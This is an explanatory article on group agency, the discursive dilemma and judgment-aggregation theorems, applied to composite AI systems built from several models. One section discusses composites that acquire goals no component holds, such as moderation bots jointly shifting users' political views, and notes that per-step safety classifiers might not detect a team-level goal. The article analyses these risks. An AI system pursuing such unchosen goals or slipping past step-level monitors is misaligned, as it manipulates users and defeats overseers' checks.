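# Group agency and the discursive dilemma in multi-model AI systems

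## Group agents and composite AI systems

Group agency is the capacity of an organised group, such as a company, a court or a state, to hold beliefs and goals as a group and to act on them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a widely discussed theory of it, most fully in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a group can hold a coherent set of attitudes that none of its members holds, but only if it reaches its decisions by certain procedures. Majority voting does not reliably produce coherent attitudes, because members whose individual views are consistent can still produce a contradictory group view when they vote. This result is called the discursive dilemma.

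List and Pettit wrote about groups of people, but the same question applies to the AI systems that engineers now build from several models, which divide up work, vote or check one another. Could the whole system have a goal that none of its models has? If so, does that depend on the models or on how they are connected?

### What it takes to be an agent

List and Pettit's starting example is a robot that moves around a table and sets upright any object it finds lying on its side. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) gives three conditions for agency. An agent needs representational states, which encode how things are, such as the robot's record of where each object lies. It needs motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be, such as every object being upright. It also needs a capacity to interact with its surroundings on the basis of both. In List's everyday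 example, someone believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants to drink some, and goes to the kitchen.

An agent may fail now and then. Poor light may mislead the robot about an object's position, or its arm may knock the object to the floor. The robot still counts as an agent if it mostly locates and handles objects correctly in normal conditions.

According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), the List–Pettit book treats the three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. Sufficiency is the bolder claim, since it means that an agent needs neither consciousness nor a brain. This claim rests on functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of what causes it and what behaviour it leads to, whatever material carries it. List concludes that agency can run on at least three kinds of hardware: biological in people and animals, electronic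 in robots and software, and social in organised groups.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for judging from outside whether a system is an agent. An observer takes the "intentional stance" towards the system, treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and predicting its behaviour on that basis. If the predictions work well and widely, the system is an agent. They do not work well for a volcano or the solar system, where an observer does better with physics. For Dennett, being an agent is just being open to successful interpretation of this kind, while List treats such success only as good evidence that the three conditions hold. If an engineer can predict an AI system by ascribing goals to it, Dennett would count the system as an agent, but on List's view the engineer still has to ask whether anything in the system functions as a belief or a goal.

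### Collections, joint actions and group agents

Most groups fail the test. List gives the example of the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at one moment. Ascribing beliefs and goals to them as a group explains nothing that their individual errands don't already explain.

A strike is a harder case, because the workers coordinate, may share an intention, and together bring about something none of them could bring about alone. List still classes it as joint action, which a group agent may rely on to get things done but which does not by itself produce a group agent. The agents in a strike are the individual workers, and an observer can explain the strike by what each of them wants and expects the others to do. The same is true of villagers who cooperate on a public good.

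Then there are groups that merely share an aim. List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, separates three things that people run together when they speak of what a group thinks. An aggregate attitude is a summary of individual attitudes, such as the average answer in a poll. A common attitude is one that the members all hold and know that they all hold: every household in a town wants a bypass, and everyone knows it. A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent in its own right. Only the last of these calls for a group agent, and it does not require the members to agree. A firm can pursue a plan that divides its own board, and List holds that even deep conflict among members leaves the group's agency intact so long as an observer still needs the group's goals to explain what the group does. (Whether that need shows group agents to be real, or only convenient to talk about,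 is a separate dispute.)

These distinctions also apply to software. Three AI agents fixing unrelated bugs for three customers are like the pedestrians. If they share a code base and avoid editing one another's files so that all can finish, their work looks more like joint action. More is needed before it makes sense to attribute goals to the three agents as a single system.

### Groups as a kind of artificial intelligence

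List also suggests that group agents are a special case of AI systems, with social instead of electronic hardware. The idea builds on the logician Rohit Parikh's phrase "social software", which covers voting systems, institutions and other procedures that one can regard as computations carried out by people. A company and an AI system each have an internal architecture. Each has to combine information from several sources, revise its beliefs as new information arrives and, to function well, meet certain standards of rationality as a whole.

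List notes one place where the parallel between group agents and AI systems weakens. People make up a group agent, and its attitudes depend on theirs, but they only cause an AI system to exist, by designing it and switching it on. The formal results about groups concern the relation between a group and the people who make it up, so they don't cover how a single model relates to its designers.

Models make up a composite AI system as members make up a committee, so List and Pettit's theory can apply to such a system more directly than to a single model. List observed in 2021 that computer scientists who study multi-agent systems had focused mostly on how the agents interact, and less on whether the system as a whole becomes an agent.

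### How engineers combine models

A composite AI system, or composite, is a set of AI models or agents, called components, connected to produce one stream of outputs or actions. The orchestration is the set of rules that determine which component does what, what each one sees, and how their outputs are combined. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, list scientific research, software engineering, infrastructure management, healthcare and finance among the fields where composites built on language models have succeeded. They also complain that designers still choose the organisational structure largely by trial and error.

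One example can illustrate the main designs. A company has a patch for a security hole in its software, and three models, A, B and C, have to decide whether to deploy it. The company's policy is to deploy the patch if it closes the hole and breaks nothing else, and otherwise to hold it back.

In an orchestrator-and-workers design, A is the orchestrator. It assigns B to test whether the hole is closed and C to test the rest of the software, then reads both reports and decides whether to release the patch. In a voting ensemble, all three models answer the whole question separately, and a fixed rule determines the result from their votes. In a pipeline of specialists, A reads the code and summarises the changes, B turns the summary into a list of risks, and C releases or blocks the patch after seeing only that list. In a discussion with a judge, A argues for deployment, B argues against it,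 and C rules on the arguments it has read. Real systems often mix these four common designs.

The largest well-documented example of the first design comes from Anthropic. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, all running an early version of that model. Their task was to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. The agents received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from an earlier formalization. The lead was instructed to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were instructed to expect work from the lead and to ask it when a task was unclear. Each agent worked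 in its own isolated virtual machine and submitted finished proofs to a shared repository, where a grader checked them. The team finished in 28.7 hours, while the earlier formalization had taken a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days.

The agents also shared a database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Early attempts at the previous formalization had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The database kept a record so that no single agent had to remember everything, and in List's terms it could plausibly count as a representational state of the team. The team's goal is easier to identify, since people wrote it down and gave it to the agents.

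Hierarchies of this kind suit current models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must interact as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

### The vocabulary of aggregation

In the theory of group judgment, a judgment is a yes-or-no attitude to a proposition. A model that puts 80% on "the patch closes the hole" has a degree of confidence, which becomes a judgment only when something, such as a threshold, turns it into a yes or a no. The agenda is the set of connected propositions on which the members and the group must judge. The voting ensemble's agenda has three propositions: the patch closes the hole, the patch breaks nothing else, and the company should deploy the patch. The policy connects them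 by requiring a yes on the third exactly when the first two both get a yes.

A model's judgments on the agenda form its judgment set, and the list of the three models' judgment sets is a profile. The first three rows below are one profile.

| | Closes the hole | Breaks nothing else | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | yes |
| Model B | yes | yes | yes |
| Model C | yes | no | no |
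| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

An aggregation rule is a function that assigns a group judgment set to every possible profile. One such rule is majority voting on each proposition, and the bottom row shows its result. Another is copying model A's judgments regardless of B's and C's.

In the example, a model that judges all three propositions and follows the policy has four possible judgment sets, one for each way of answering the first two questions. Three models therefore have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible profiles. If the group's judgment set must also follow the policy, a rule assigns one of four sets to each profile, so there are 4⁶⁴ possible rules, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Most of these rules are useless. Majority voting is not one of the 4⁶⁴, because for some profiles it produces a set that breaks the policy.

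The vocabulary of judgment aggregation fits some designs better than others. In the pipeline, C never sees the code and may have no judgment on whether the patch fixes the vulnerability, so there may be no full profile of judgments to aggregate.

### Why the question arises

In 2019, some saw systems of many AI components as a way to avoid dangerous agents altogether. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could take the form of a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text, designing a part or developing new services. Nobody would need to build an all-purpose agent with its own goals. Drexler called the case for treating such a collection as a single agent "extraordinarily weak".

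That remark was about agents whose choices all maximise a single measure of how good outcomes are. Drexler pointed out that there is no standard way to add up such measures across several agents, and that a set of individually rational agents need not maximise anything as a set. Services can also compete, with one proposing a plan and another criticising it, and a client can choose between rival services, which is not possible with a single agent.

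These are good arguments against the idea that services must merge into a single maximiser, but weaker ones against group agency in List and Pettit's sense. None of the three conditions involves maximising, and members of a group agent can disagree and compete. Two departments of the same firm can also give a customer different answers, which hardly shows that the firm has no goals. Drexler did not rule out services adding up to an agent, and wrote that the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviour "must be a real concern".

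*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides that concern in two. A collective may gain capabilities that its members lack, as when narrow systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals combine into one that can design dangerous compounds. It may also acquire goals. A single termite does not have the goal of building a mound, but ascribing that goal to the colony predicts its behaviour very well. In the paper's hypothetical AI example, moderation bots on a social network, each built only to raise engagement or filter out unwanted content, might together shift users' political views in a systematic direction.

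Either danger can occur without the other. Fan and colleagues propose to measure what collaboration adds by the ratio Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S, where Φ_M is the performance of the composite and Φ_S is the best that a single agent achieves with the same resources. A ratio above 1 means that the components do better together, but it doesn't show whether the composite has a goal that its components lack. A bad collective result doesn't show this either. Anthropic warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted global outcomes, but such outcomes can arise without a collective goal, as traffic jams do.

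Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, provides a cleaner case. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) discusses the actor-critic design. The critic tries to predict accurately how much reward an action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part pursues the reward itself, but the pair behaves as if it did.

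That comes close to an irreducible goal, meaning a goal of the composite that nobody could infer from any component's goal or from the components' attitudes to that same matter. This example is not very worrying, since designers combine an actor with a critic in order to get reward. A composite with a goal that nobody chose would be more worrying, but in early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no example among advanced AI agents. They also doubted that existing tools would easily find one, because methods for uncovering a single agent's goals, such as examining the inside of its network, might not work on a group. Safety checks on individual steps have a similar limit. In the Fermat experiment, a classifier examined every shell command and file edit before it ran, but a goal that belonged only to the team might not have been visible in any one of them.

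## The discursive dilemma

Lawyers noticed the discursive dilemma before philosophers did. In 1986 the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager pointed out that a court with several judges can reach opposite verdicts from the same opinions, depending on which votes it counts. In *The theory of judgment aggregation*, List (2009) mentions a similar example from 1921, but modern research grew out of Kornhauser and Sager's work.

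### The court and the workplace

Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, gave the version of the dilemma that later writers adopted. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable exactly when there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
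| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly to their own findings. If the court counts the votes on liability, the defendant wins by two to one. If it counts the votes on the contract and the breach separately, then applies the law to the results, the defendant loses. Kornhauser later named this the doctrinal paradox. It happens because each majority is a different pair of judges. Judges 1 and 3 find a valid contract, judges 2 and 3 find a breach, and only judge 3 finds both.

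In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) describes a sharper conflict in an employee-owned company. The employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
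| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Unlike the judges, one of whom found the defendant liable, all three employees vote against the sacrifice, even though each reason for it has majority support. A chairperson who held a vote on each reason and drew the conclusion from the results would commit the employees to a sacrifice that none of them supports.

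### Responsiveness or rationality

Courts follow legal doctrine on which issues to settle and how those issues bear on the verdict. Pettit argued that the conflict can arise without such doctrine, in any group whose members regard several questions as connected, such as a promotions committee, a trust that follows its founder's instructions or a political party writing its programme.

He also saw that a group has options beyond the court's two ways of counting. It can keep its vote on the conclusion and give up one of the premises. The employees could refuse the sacrifice and infer that the danger is not serious, although two of the three think it is. The votes do not settle which premise to drop, since each has the same two-to-one support.

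List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, drew a general lesson. A group can let its members' votes on each question settle its answer to that question. This makes the group responsive to its members, but it may end up accepting premises while rejecting what follows from them. Or it can insist on collective rationality, in which case it must be ready to overrule a majority on at least one question. Pettit calls this a dilemma because it is a hard choice and not, strictly speaking, a paradox. It is "discursive" because it comes from reasoning together, with or without legal doctrine. (List and Pettit also proved a general theorem, which covers many rules besides majority voting.)

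List's review adds that the dilemma does not depend on labelling some propositions as premises and others as conclusions. Majority voting can produce inconsistent judgments whenever the agenda yields three or more claims that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can. In the contract case, these claims are that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it and that the defendant is not liable. Any two of them are compatible. If the questions on an agenda are logically unrelated, majority voting produces consistent judgments.

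Kornhauser and Sager thought Pettit had taken the idea too far. In *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004), they imagine three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa think the quality of the food should decide. Lisa and Jane think the rib restaurant has the better food. But Jane cares more about convenience and the bistro is nearby, so she and Patricia vote for the bistro. The pattern is formally the same as in the court, yet it would be bizarre to overrule Jane's vote because of her opinion about the food. When a group is only adding up what its members prefer, it has good reason to ignore why they prefer it. The objection is weaker when the question has a factually correct answer, such as whether a patch will break a company's software.

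A reader of the forum post *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* raised the more basic objection that nobody has contradicted anything, because different majorities decide the different questions and no single majority believes the premises and denies the conclusion. That is true of the members, but a court has to publish one judgment with its reasons, and a company has to act on one set of findings. The contradiction matters once a group needs a position on all the connected questions, and groups that need only a conclusion can often avoid it.

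### Three models and a patch

The three models from the patch example can disagree in the same way as the judges. The company's policy sets two conditions for deployment, P ("the patch fixes the flaw") and Q ("it breaks nothing else"). Suppose A accepts both, B accepts only P and C accepts only Q.

| | P: fixes the flaw | Q: breaks nothing else | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | yes |
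| Model B | yes | no | no |
| Model C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

All three models follow the policy, but their majority judgments break it. The computer science paper *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) uses almost the same case, in which a committee decides whether to deploy a protocol that must be both secure and scalable.

If the orchestration counts only the votes in the last column, the composite holds the patch back and takes no position on P or Q, so there is no inconsistency yet. Inconsistency arises when other parts of the system need answers to P and Q. A component that drafts customer notices from the recorded majorities would announce that the patch works and is harmless, while the component that controls releases would refuse to ship it.

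### Votes over time and votes on numbers

The conflict can also arise when a group votes on connected questions at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that announces a tax cut in January and an increase in defence spending in June, each after a majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If the party refuses to borrow, its earlier announcements commit it to cutting other spending, but a majority of members may oppose that. One third of the party might want both policies and accept the spending cuts, another third might want only the tax cut, and the rest might want only the increase in defence spending.

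Pettit thought this version was more common than the courtroom one. Members of ordinary groups often vote the same way for different reasons and never agree on a list of premises. But their decisions accumulate, and sooner or later their past decisions imply an answer to a question they have not yet voted on.

Composites that keep shared logs also build up records. The three models might endorse P on Monday and Q on Tuesday, each time by two votes to one, and then vote against deployment on Wednesday. Someone who checked any one of these votes on the day would see nothing wrong with it.

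The conflict can also arise with numerical answers. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
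| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

In each expert's forecasts, output per worker times workforce equals GDP. This does not hold for the medians, because 106,000 times 26 million is 2,756 billion, while the median GDP forecast is 2,900 billion. The median output and workforce forecasts both come from Expert 3, but the median GDP forecast comes from Expert 1. Averaging fails as well, since the average output per worker and average workforce imply a GDP of 3,090 billion, which differs from the average GDP forecast. Dietrich and List note that the same problem arises when combining the inputs of several AI agents.

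### How often the conflict arises

With three models, a conflict requires three different judgment sets, because two models with the same set would form the majority on every proposition and their judgments would be the group's. It also requires a majority for each premise, so one model must accept both premises, one only P and one only Q. The three models can fill these roles in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. There are 64 possible profiles, so if the models judge independently and each of the four judgment sets is equally likely, the conflict arises in 6/64 of cases, or about 9.4%.

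That figure includes many profiles in which the patch plainly fails. Majorities accept both P and Q in only 16 of the 64 profiles, and in 6 of those 16 (37.5%) a majority still votes against deployment. If the policy has a third test, majorities accept all three tests in 64 profiles, and the conflict occurs in 42 of them, or about 66%.

In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) calculated how often collective inconsistencies occur in larger groups of independent members. The table gives three of his scenarios.

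| Members | All four judgment sets 25% likely | Both premises 26%, only P 25%, only Q 25%, neither 24% | Both premises 24%, only P 27%, only Q 25%, neither 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.4% | 9.8% | 9.7% |
| 11 | 21.6% | 23.7% | 21.4% |
| 101 | 25.0% | 33.6% | 23.8% |
| 1,501 | 25.0% | 61.0% | 16.8% |

The limit in the first scenario is 25% because both premises pass a quarter of the time, while deployment almost never gets a majority. In a large, evenly divided group, each premise has a 50% chance of passing, but only about a quarter of the members accept both.

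Small differences in support for the premises can greatly change how often the conflict occurs in large groups. In the second scenario, each premise has 51% support, and the frequency approaches 100% as the group grows. In the third, Q has only 49% support, so a large group will almost always reject it and the frequency falls towards zero.

List also calculated how likely the conflict is when members are better than chance at judging each premise. Suppose that both premises are true and that each member judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the other. The share of members who accept both is then about p². If p is between 50% and about 71% (the square root of one half), a large group is nearly certain to have a majority for each premise but a majority against the conclusion. Above 71%, this conflict becomes rare as the group grows. With ten premises, the threshold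 is about 93%. If at least one premise is false, the conflict is rare in large groups of better-than-chance members.

### Models that make the same mistakes

These figures assume that members judge independently, but AI models do not. In the extreme case, copies of one model that always returned the same judgment set could never produce the conflict. Real copies differ somewhat, because models usually pick their words partly at random. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level multiple-choice questions 50 times each. On average, 89% of the answers to a question matched the most common one.

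Correlation between the models' judgments makes the conflict less frequent. The conflict occurs only when exactly one model rejects P and a different one rejects Q. If judgments are independent and evenly balanced, exactly one of three models rejects a given premise with probability 3/8, and the two dissenters are different models two times in three. The probability of conflict is therefore 3/8 × 3/8 × 2/3, which is 6/64 again. If the models' judgments on each premise instead have a correlation of r, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the chance of a lone dissenter on a premise is multiplied by 1 − r. Since the conflict needs a lone dissenter on both premises, its frequency becomes 6/64 × (1 − r)².

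Measured correlations between models are high enough to make the conflict much less common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. If judgments about the patch were correlated to the same degree, the conflict would arise in about 3.5% of cases instead of 9.4%.

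Errors overlap even more among models from the same family. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of 21 model configurations to check product labels, found an error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the same formula, the conflict would arise in about 2.1% of cases within a family and 4.1% across families. The formula is a simplification because it treats the three models alike and assumes that their judgments on P are independent of their judgments on Q. A committee of people would probably face this conflict more often, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

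Using models from several companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6, and still found more shared wrong answers than chance would produce. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing differed most as for the pairs whose writing was most similar.

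A low rate of conflict is therefore not evidence that a composite is working well. Ding found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. An engineer who picks dissimilar models so that they can catch one another's mistakes should expect more conflicts.

Copies of one model can also produce the conflict often on a particular question, even if they rarely do so overall. They agree because they share leanings, and the model may have no clear leaning on some patches. Suppose it accepts both premises 33% of the time, only P 33% of the time and only Q 33% of the time. Separate samples then behave like List's independent members, and he calculated this case. Three samples produce the conflict 21.6% of the time. A developer might draw 31 samples in the hope of settling the matter, but they would produce the conflict 91% of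 the time.

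## The impossibility theorems for judgment aggregation

Since majority voting can leave three models with judgments that break the company's policy, an engineer might try another rule, such as a two-thirds threshold or unanimity. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule that keeps a few basic features of majority voting can guarantee complete and consistent judgments. Later theorems cover more rules and show which agendas, or sets of propositions to be judged, lead to this impossibility.

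### The theorem of 2002

List and Pettit consider a group of two or more members whose agenda contains at least two logically unrelated propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation, "not both". The patch agenda fits this description because the company's policy makes "deploy" equivalent to "P and Q". They place three conditions on the aggregation rule (universal domain, anonymity and systematicity) and require the group's judgment set to be complete, consistent and deductively closed. They prove that no aggregation rule satisfies all these requirements. According to List's review, the same holds if the agenda contains "P or Q" or "if P then Q" in place of "P and Q".

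Universal domain means that the rule gives a result for every profile in which each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. For a composite, the rule must handle any combination of coherent answers from the components, because nobody knows in advance what patches will arrive. Real models sometimes contradict themselves, but this doesn't avoid the impossibility, because a rule that fails on coherent answers will still fail if it has to handle incoherent ones as well.

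Anonymity means that the group's judgments don't depend on who holds which judgment set. If models A and B swapped answers, they would stay the same. A voting ensemble with equal votes satisfies anonymity, and an orchestrator that can overrule its workers violates it. List and Pettit find the condition compelling, and among judges or citizens it is a matter of fairness. An engineer has less reason to insist on it, though equal votes are a sensible default when nobody knows which model is most reliable.

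Systematicity has two parts. Independence requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition. Neutrality requires this dependence to be the same for every proposition. A composite satisfies both if the same vote-counting code handles every question and reads only the answers to that question. If the company requires two votes on "fixes the flaw" but three on "breaks nothing else", it gives up neutrality. If it works out the deployment decision from the other two results, it gives up independence. List and Pettit concede that systematicity is a demanding condition.

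Completeness of the output means that the group accepts each proposition on the agenda or its negation, and consistency means that it never accepts both. This form of consistency is weak. A group that accepted P, Q and "not both P and Q" would satisfy it, since none of the three is the negation of another. Deductive closure rules this out by requiring the group to accept every proposition on the agenda that follows from those it already accepts. The group would then have to accept "P and Q", which is the negation of "not both P and Q". Later authors usually define a consistent set as one whose members could all be true together, so they need no separate closure condition.

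### The proof

Suppose a rule meets all the conditions. By anonymity, the rule considers only how many members accept a proposition, not which members. By systematicity, it treats every proposition the same way. So if two propositions have the same number of supporters, the group accepts both or neither.

Now take a group with an odd number of members, n, and divide it as follows.

| Members who accept | How many | P | Q | P and Q | Not both |
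|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both P and Q | (n − 1)/2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Only P | 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Only Q | 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Neither | (n − 3)/2 | no | no | no | yes |
| Total support | | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 | (n − 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |

P, Q and "not both" have equal support, so the group accepts all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept "P and Q", which contradicts "not both". If it accepts none of them, it has not accepted "not both", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". Deductive closure then requires it to accept P, which contradicts its accepting none of the three. Either way the rule breaks one of the conditions, so no such rule exists.

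The proof is shorter when the group has an even number of members. If half the group accepts "P and Q" and the other half accepts "not both", the two propositions have equal support, so the group accepts both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. The theorem also holds for an odd number of members, who cannot tie if their judgments are complete, so it is not only about ties.

When n is 3, the table describes the patch case exactly. With so few models, it is possible to check every candidate rule. A proposition can get 0, 1, 2 or 3 votes, and under anonymity and systematicity a rule only has to specify which of these totals lead to acceptance. That gives 2⁴ = 16 rules. If a proposition gets k votes, its negation gets 3 − k, and the group must accept exactly one of the two. Unanimity fails here, because a two-to-one split leaves the group with no judgment at all. Only four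 rules pass:

| Totals that lead to acceptance | P (2 votes) | Q (2 votes) | Deploy (1 vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 (majority voting) | yes | yes | no |
| 0 or 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 0 or 1 | no | no | yes |
| 1 or 3 | no | no | yes |

All four break the policy. Majority voting is the only one anyone would seriously propose, but the others show that the problem is not specific to majority voting.

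### Dropping anonymity

Anonymity matters less for models than for people, so an engineer might give the models unequal weights to avoid the theorem. Weights of 3, 2 and 2 would produce the same results as equal weights, because any two models could still outvote the third. Weights of 3, 1 and 1 would let model A decide everything.

There is nothing in between, and this is true of other rules as well as weighted voting. List's review describes a theorem by Pauly and van Hees (2006) that drops anonymity from the 2002 theorem and keeps the other conditions. The only rules that satisfy them are dictatorships, under which the group's judgment set is always that of one particular member. If model A were the dictator, the composite would copy it even when B and C both disagreed, so the engineer could save money by switching B and C off without changing the output.

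The patch case shows how a dictator emerges. A set of models wins if the group accepts a proposition whenever exactly those models accept it. By systematicity, the same sets win on every proposition. Suppose that A and B win together, and that A and C also win together. In the patch case, A and B accept P, and A and C accept Q, so the group accepts both. The policy then requires the group to accept deployment, which only A accepts, so A wins alone.

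List gives a general version of this argument. The members that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set. If a unanimous group always wins, the empty set cannot win, so at least one member must belong to every winning set. Any set that includes this member wins, because otherwise the members outside the set would win without them. When three models vote by majority, any two of them win, but the three pairs have no member in common, so majority voting leads to a contradiction rather than a dictator.

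### Which agendas force a dictatorship

The impossibility results depend as much on the agenda as on the aggregation rule. In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) identified two properties of an agenda that together cause problems for systematic rules.

The agenda must be non-simple, meaning that it contains three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can. This property exposes majority voting to the discursive dilemma. The agenda must also contain a set of propositions, of any size, that clash in this way but become consistent when one negates an even number of them. On the patch agenda, P, Q and "do not deploy" clash. Negating P and Q removes the clash, since the company can consistently hold back a patch that leaves the flaw open and breaks something else.

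On agendas with both properties, every systematic rule with universal domain and rational output is either a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship, in which the group always believes the opposite of what one member believes. An inverse dictatorship would break the policy on the patch agenda, so only dictatorships remain there. With three or more members, agendas that lack at least one of these properties allow other such rules.

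Systematicity is a strong condition, so later theorems require only independence. They add unanimity preservation: the group adopts any judgment set that all its members share. Dictatorship then follows only if the agenda's propositions are much more densely connected. Nehring and Puppe called the required property total blockedness. An agenda is totally blocked if a chain of inferences leads from any answer to any other, whether to the same question or a different one. Each inference may use other propositions from the agenda as assumptions.

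Nehring and Puppe's theorems also assume monotonicity, meaning that an extra supporter never turns acceptance into rejection. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, settled the case without monotonicity. The table gives four results from List's review, which all assume universal domain and a complete, consistent output.

| Agenda | Further conditions on the rule | Rules that remain | Does the patch agenda qualify? |
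|---|---|---|---|
| Non-simple, with even negation | Systematicity | Dictatorships and inverse dictatorships | Yes |
| Non-simple | Systematicity, monotonicity | Dictatorships | Yes |
| Totally blocked, with even negation | Independence, unanimity preservation | Dictatorships | No |
| Totally blocked | Independence, unanimity preservation, monotonicity | Dictatorships | No |

The last two results do not apply to the patch agenda. Dokow and Holzman use an agenda of the same form as an example, and show that rejecting one proposition in it never commits anyone to accepting another. For instance, a model that accepts P but refuses to deploy must reject Q.

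This leaves room for a rule that gives every model a veto. The group accepts each of P, Q and deployment only if all three models accept it, and otherwise rejects it. All three models accept deployment exactly when all three accept both P and Q, so the result always follows the policy. The rule satisfies independence, anonymity and monotonicity. It violates neutrality, because "the patch fixes the flaw" needs three votes while its negation needs only one.

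One more question is enough to close this gap. Suppose the company also has to decide whether to keep a patch for further work, and its policy is to keep the patch if it passes at least one of the two tests. In the patch case all three models vote to keep it, since each of them accepts P or Q. The veto rule therefore keeps the patch while denying that it passes either test. A "no" can now lead to a "yes", because a patch that fails one test but deserves further work must pass the other. With this addition, the agenda meets Dokow and Holzman's conditions, and every independent rule that preserves unanimity is a dictatorship. (The ranking of three options is another such agenda, and Arrow's famous theorem about preferences follows from it.)

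Even the 2002 theorem does not apply to some other agendas. Suppose three models judge whether each of two servers runs the new version of some software, and whether both run the same version. Only an old and a new version exist, so "same version" is true exactly when the answers for the two servers match. Let the group accept a proposition if an odd number of the models accept it.

| | Server 1 is new | Server 2 is new | Same version |
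|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | yes |
| Model B | yes | no | no |
| Model C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |
| Odd-number rule | no | no | yes |

The majority judgments are inconsistent, but the odd-number rule produces a consistent set for this and every other profile. Each model's judgment set has an odd number of yeses, and combining three such sets by this rule preserves that property. The rule also satisfies anonymity and systematicity. It is nevertheless a bad way to find out what the servers are running, because two of the three models classify server 1 as new and the rule classifies it as old. Dokow and Holzman call escapes of this kind narrow and unattractive. Such escapes arise only when every connection between the questions concerns whether some number of yeses is odd or even.

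For most agendas, then, a reasonable rule that judges question by question has to be lopsided like the veto rule. Dietrich and List (2005) made this precise in *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*. They call a rule unbiased if it treats each proposition and its negation alike, even if it treats different propositions differently. On the patch agenda, and on nearly all the standard examples, every unbiased rule that preserves unanimity is a dictatorship. A lopsided rule may be tolerable for security patches, where the company could want a tilt towards "no", but it is harder to accept when neither answer is safer.

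Recent work suggests that impossibility does not require a complicated agenda. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, study judgments about what must be the case. Their agenda uses only one basic proposition, P, and no "and" or "if". It contains "P must hold", "it must be that P must hold" and so on. What must hold depends on which possible situations are reachable from which others. When those situations form a suitable ring, every unbiased rule that preserves unanimity is again a dictatorship.

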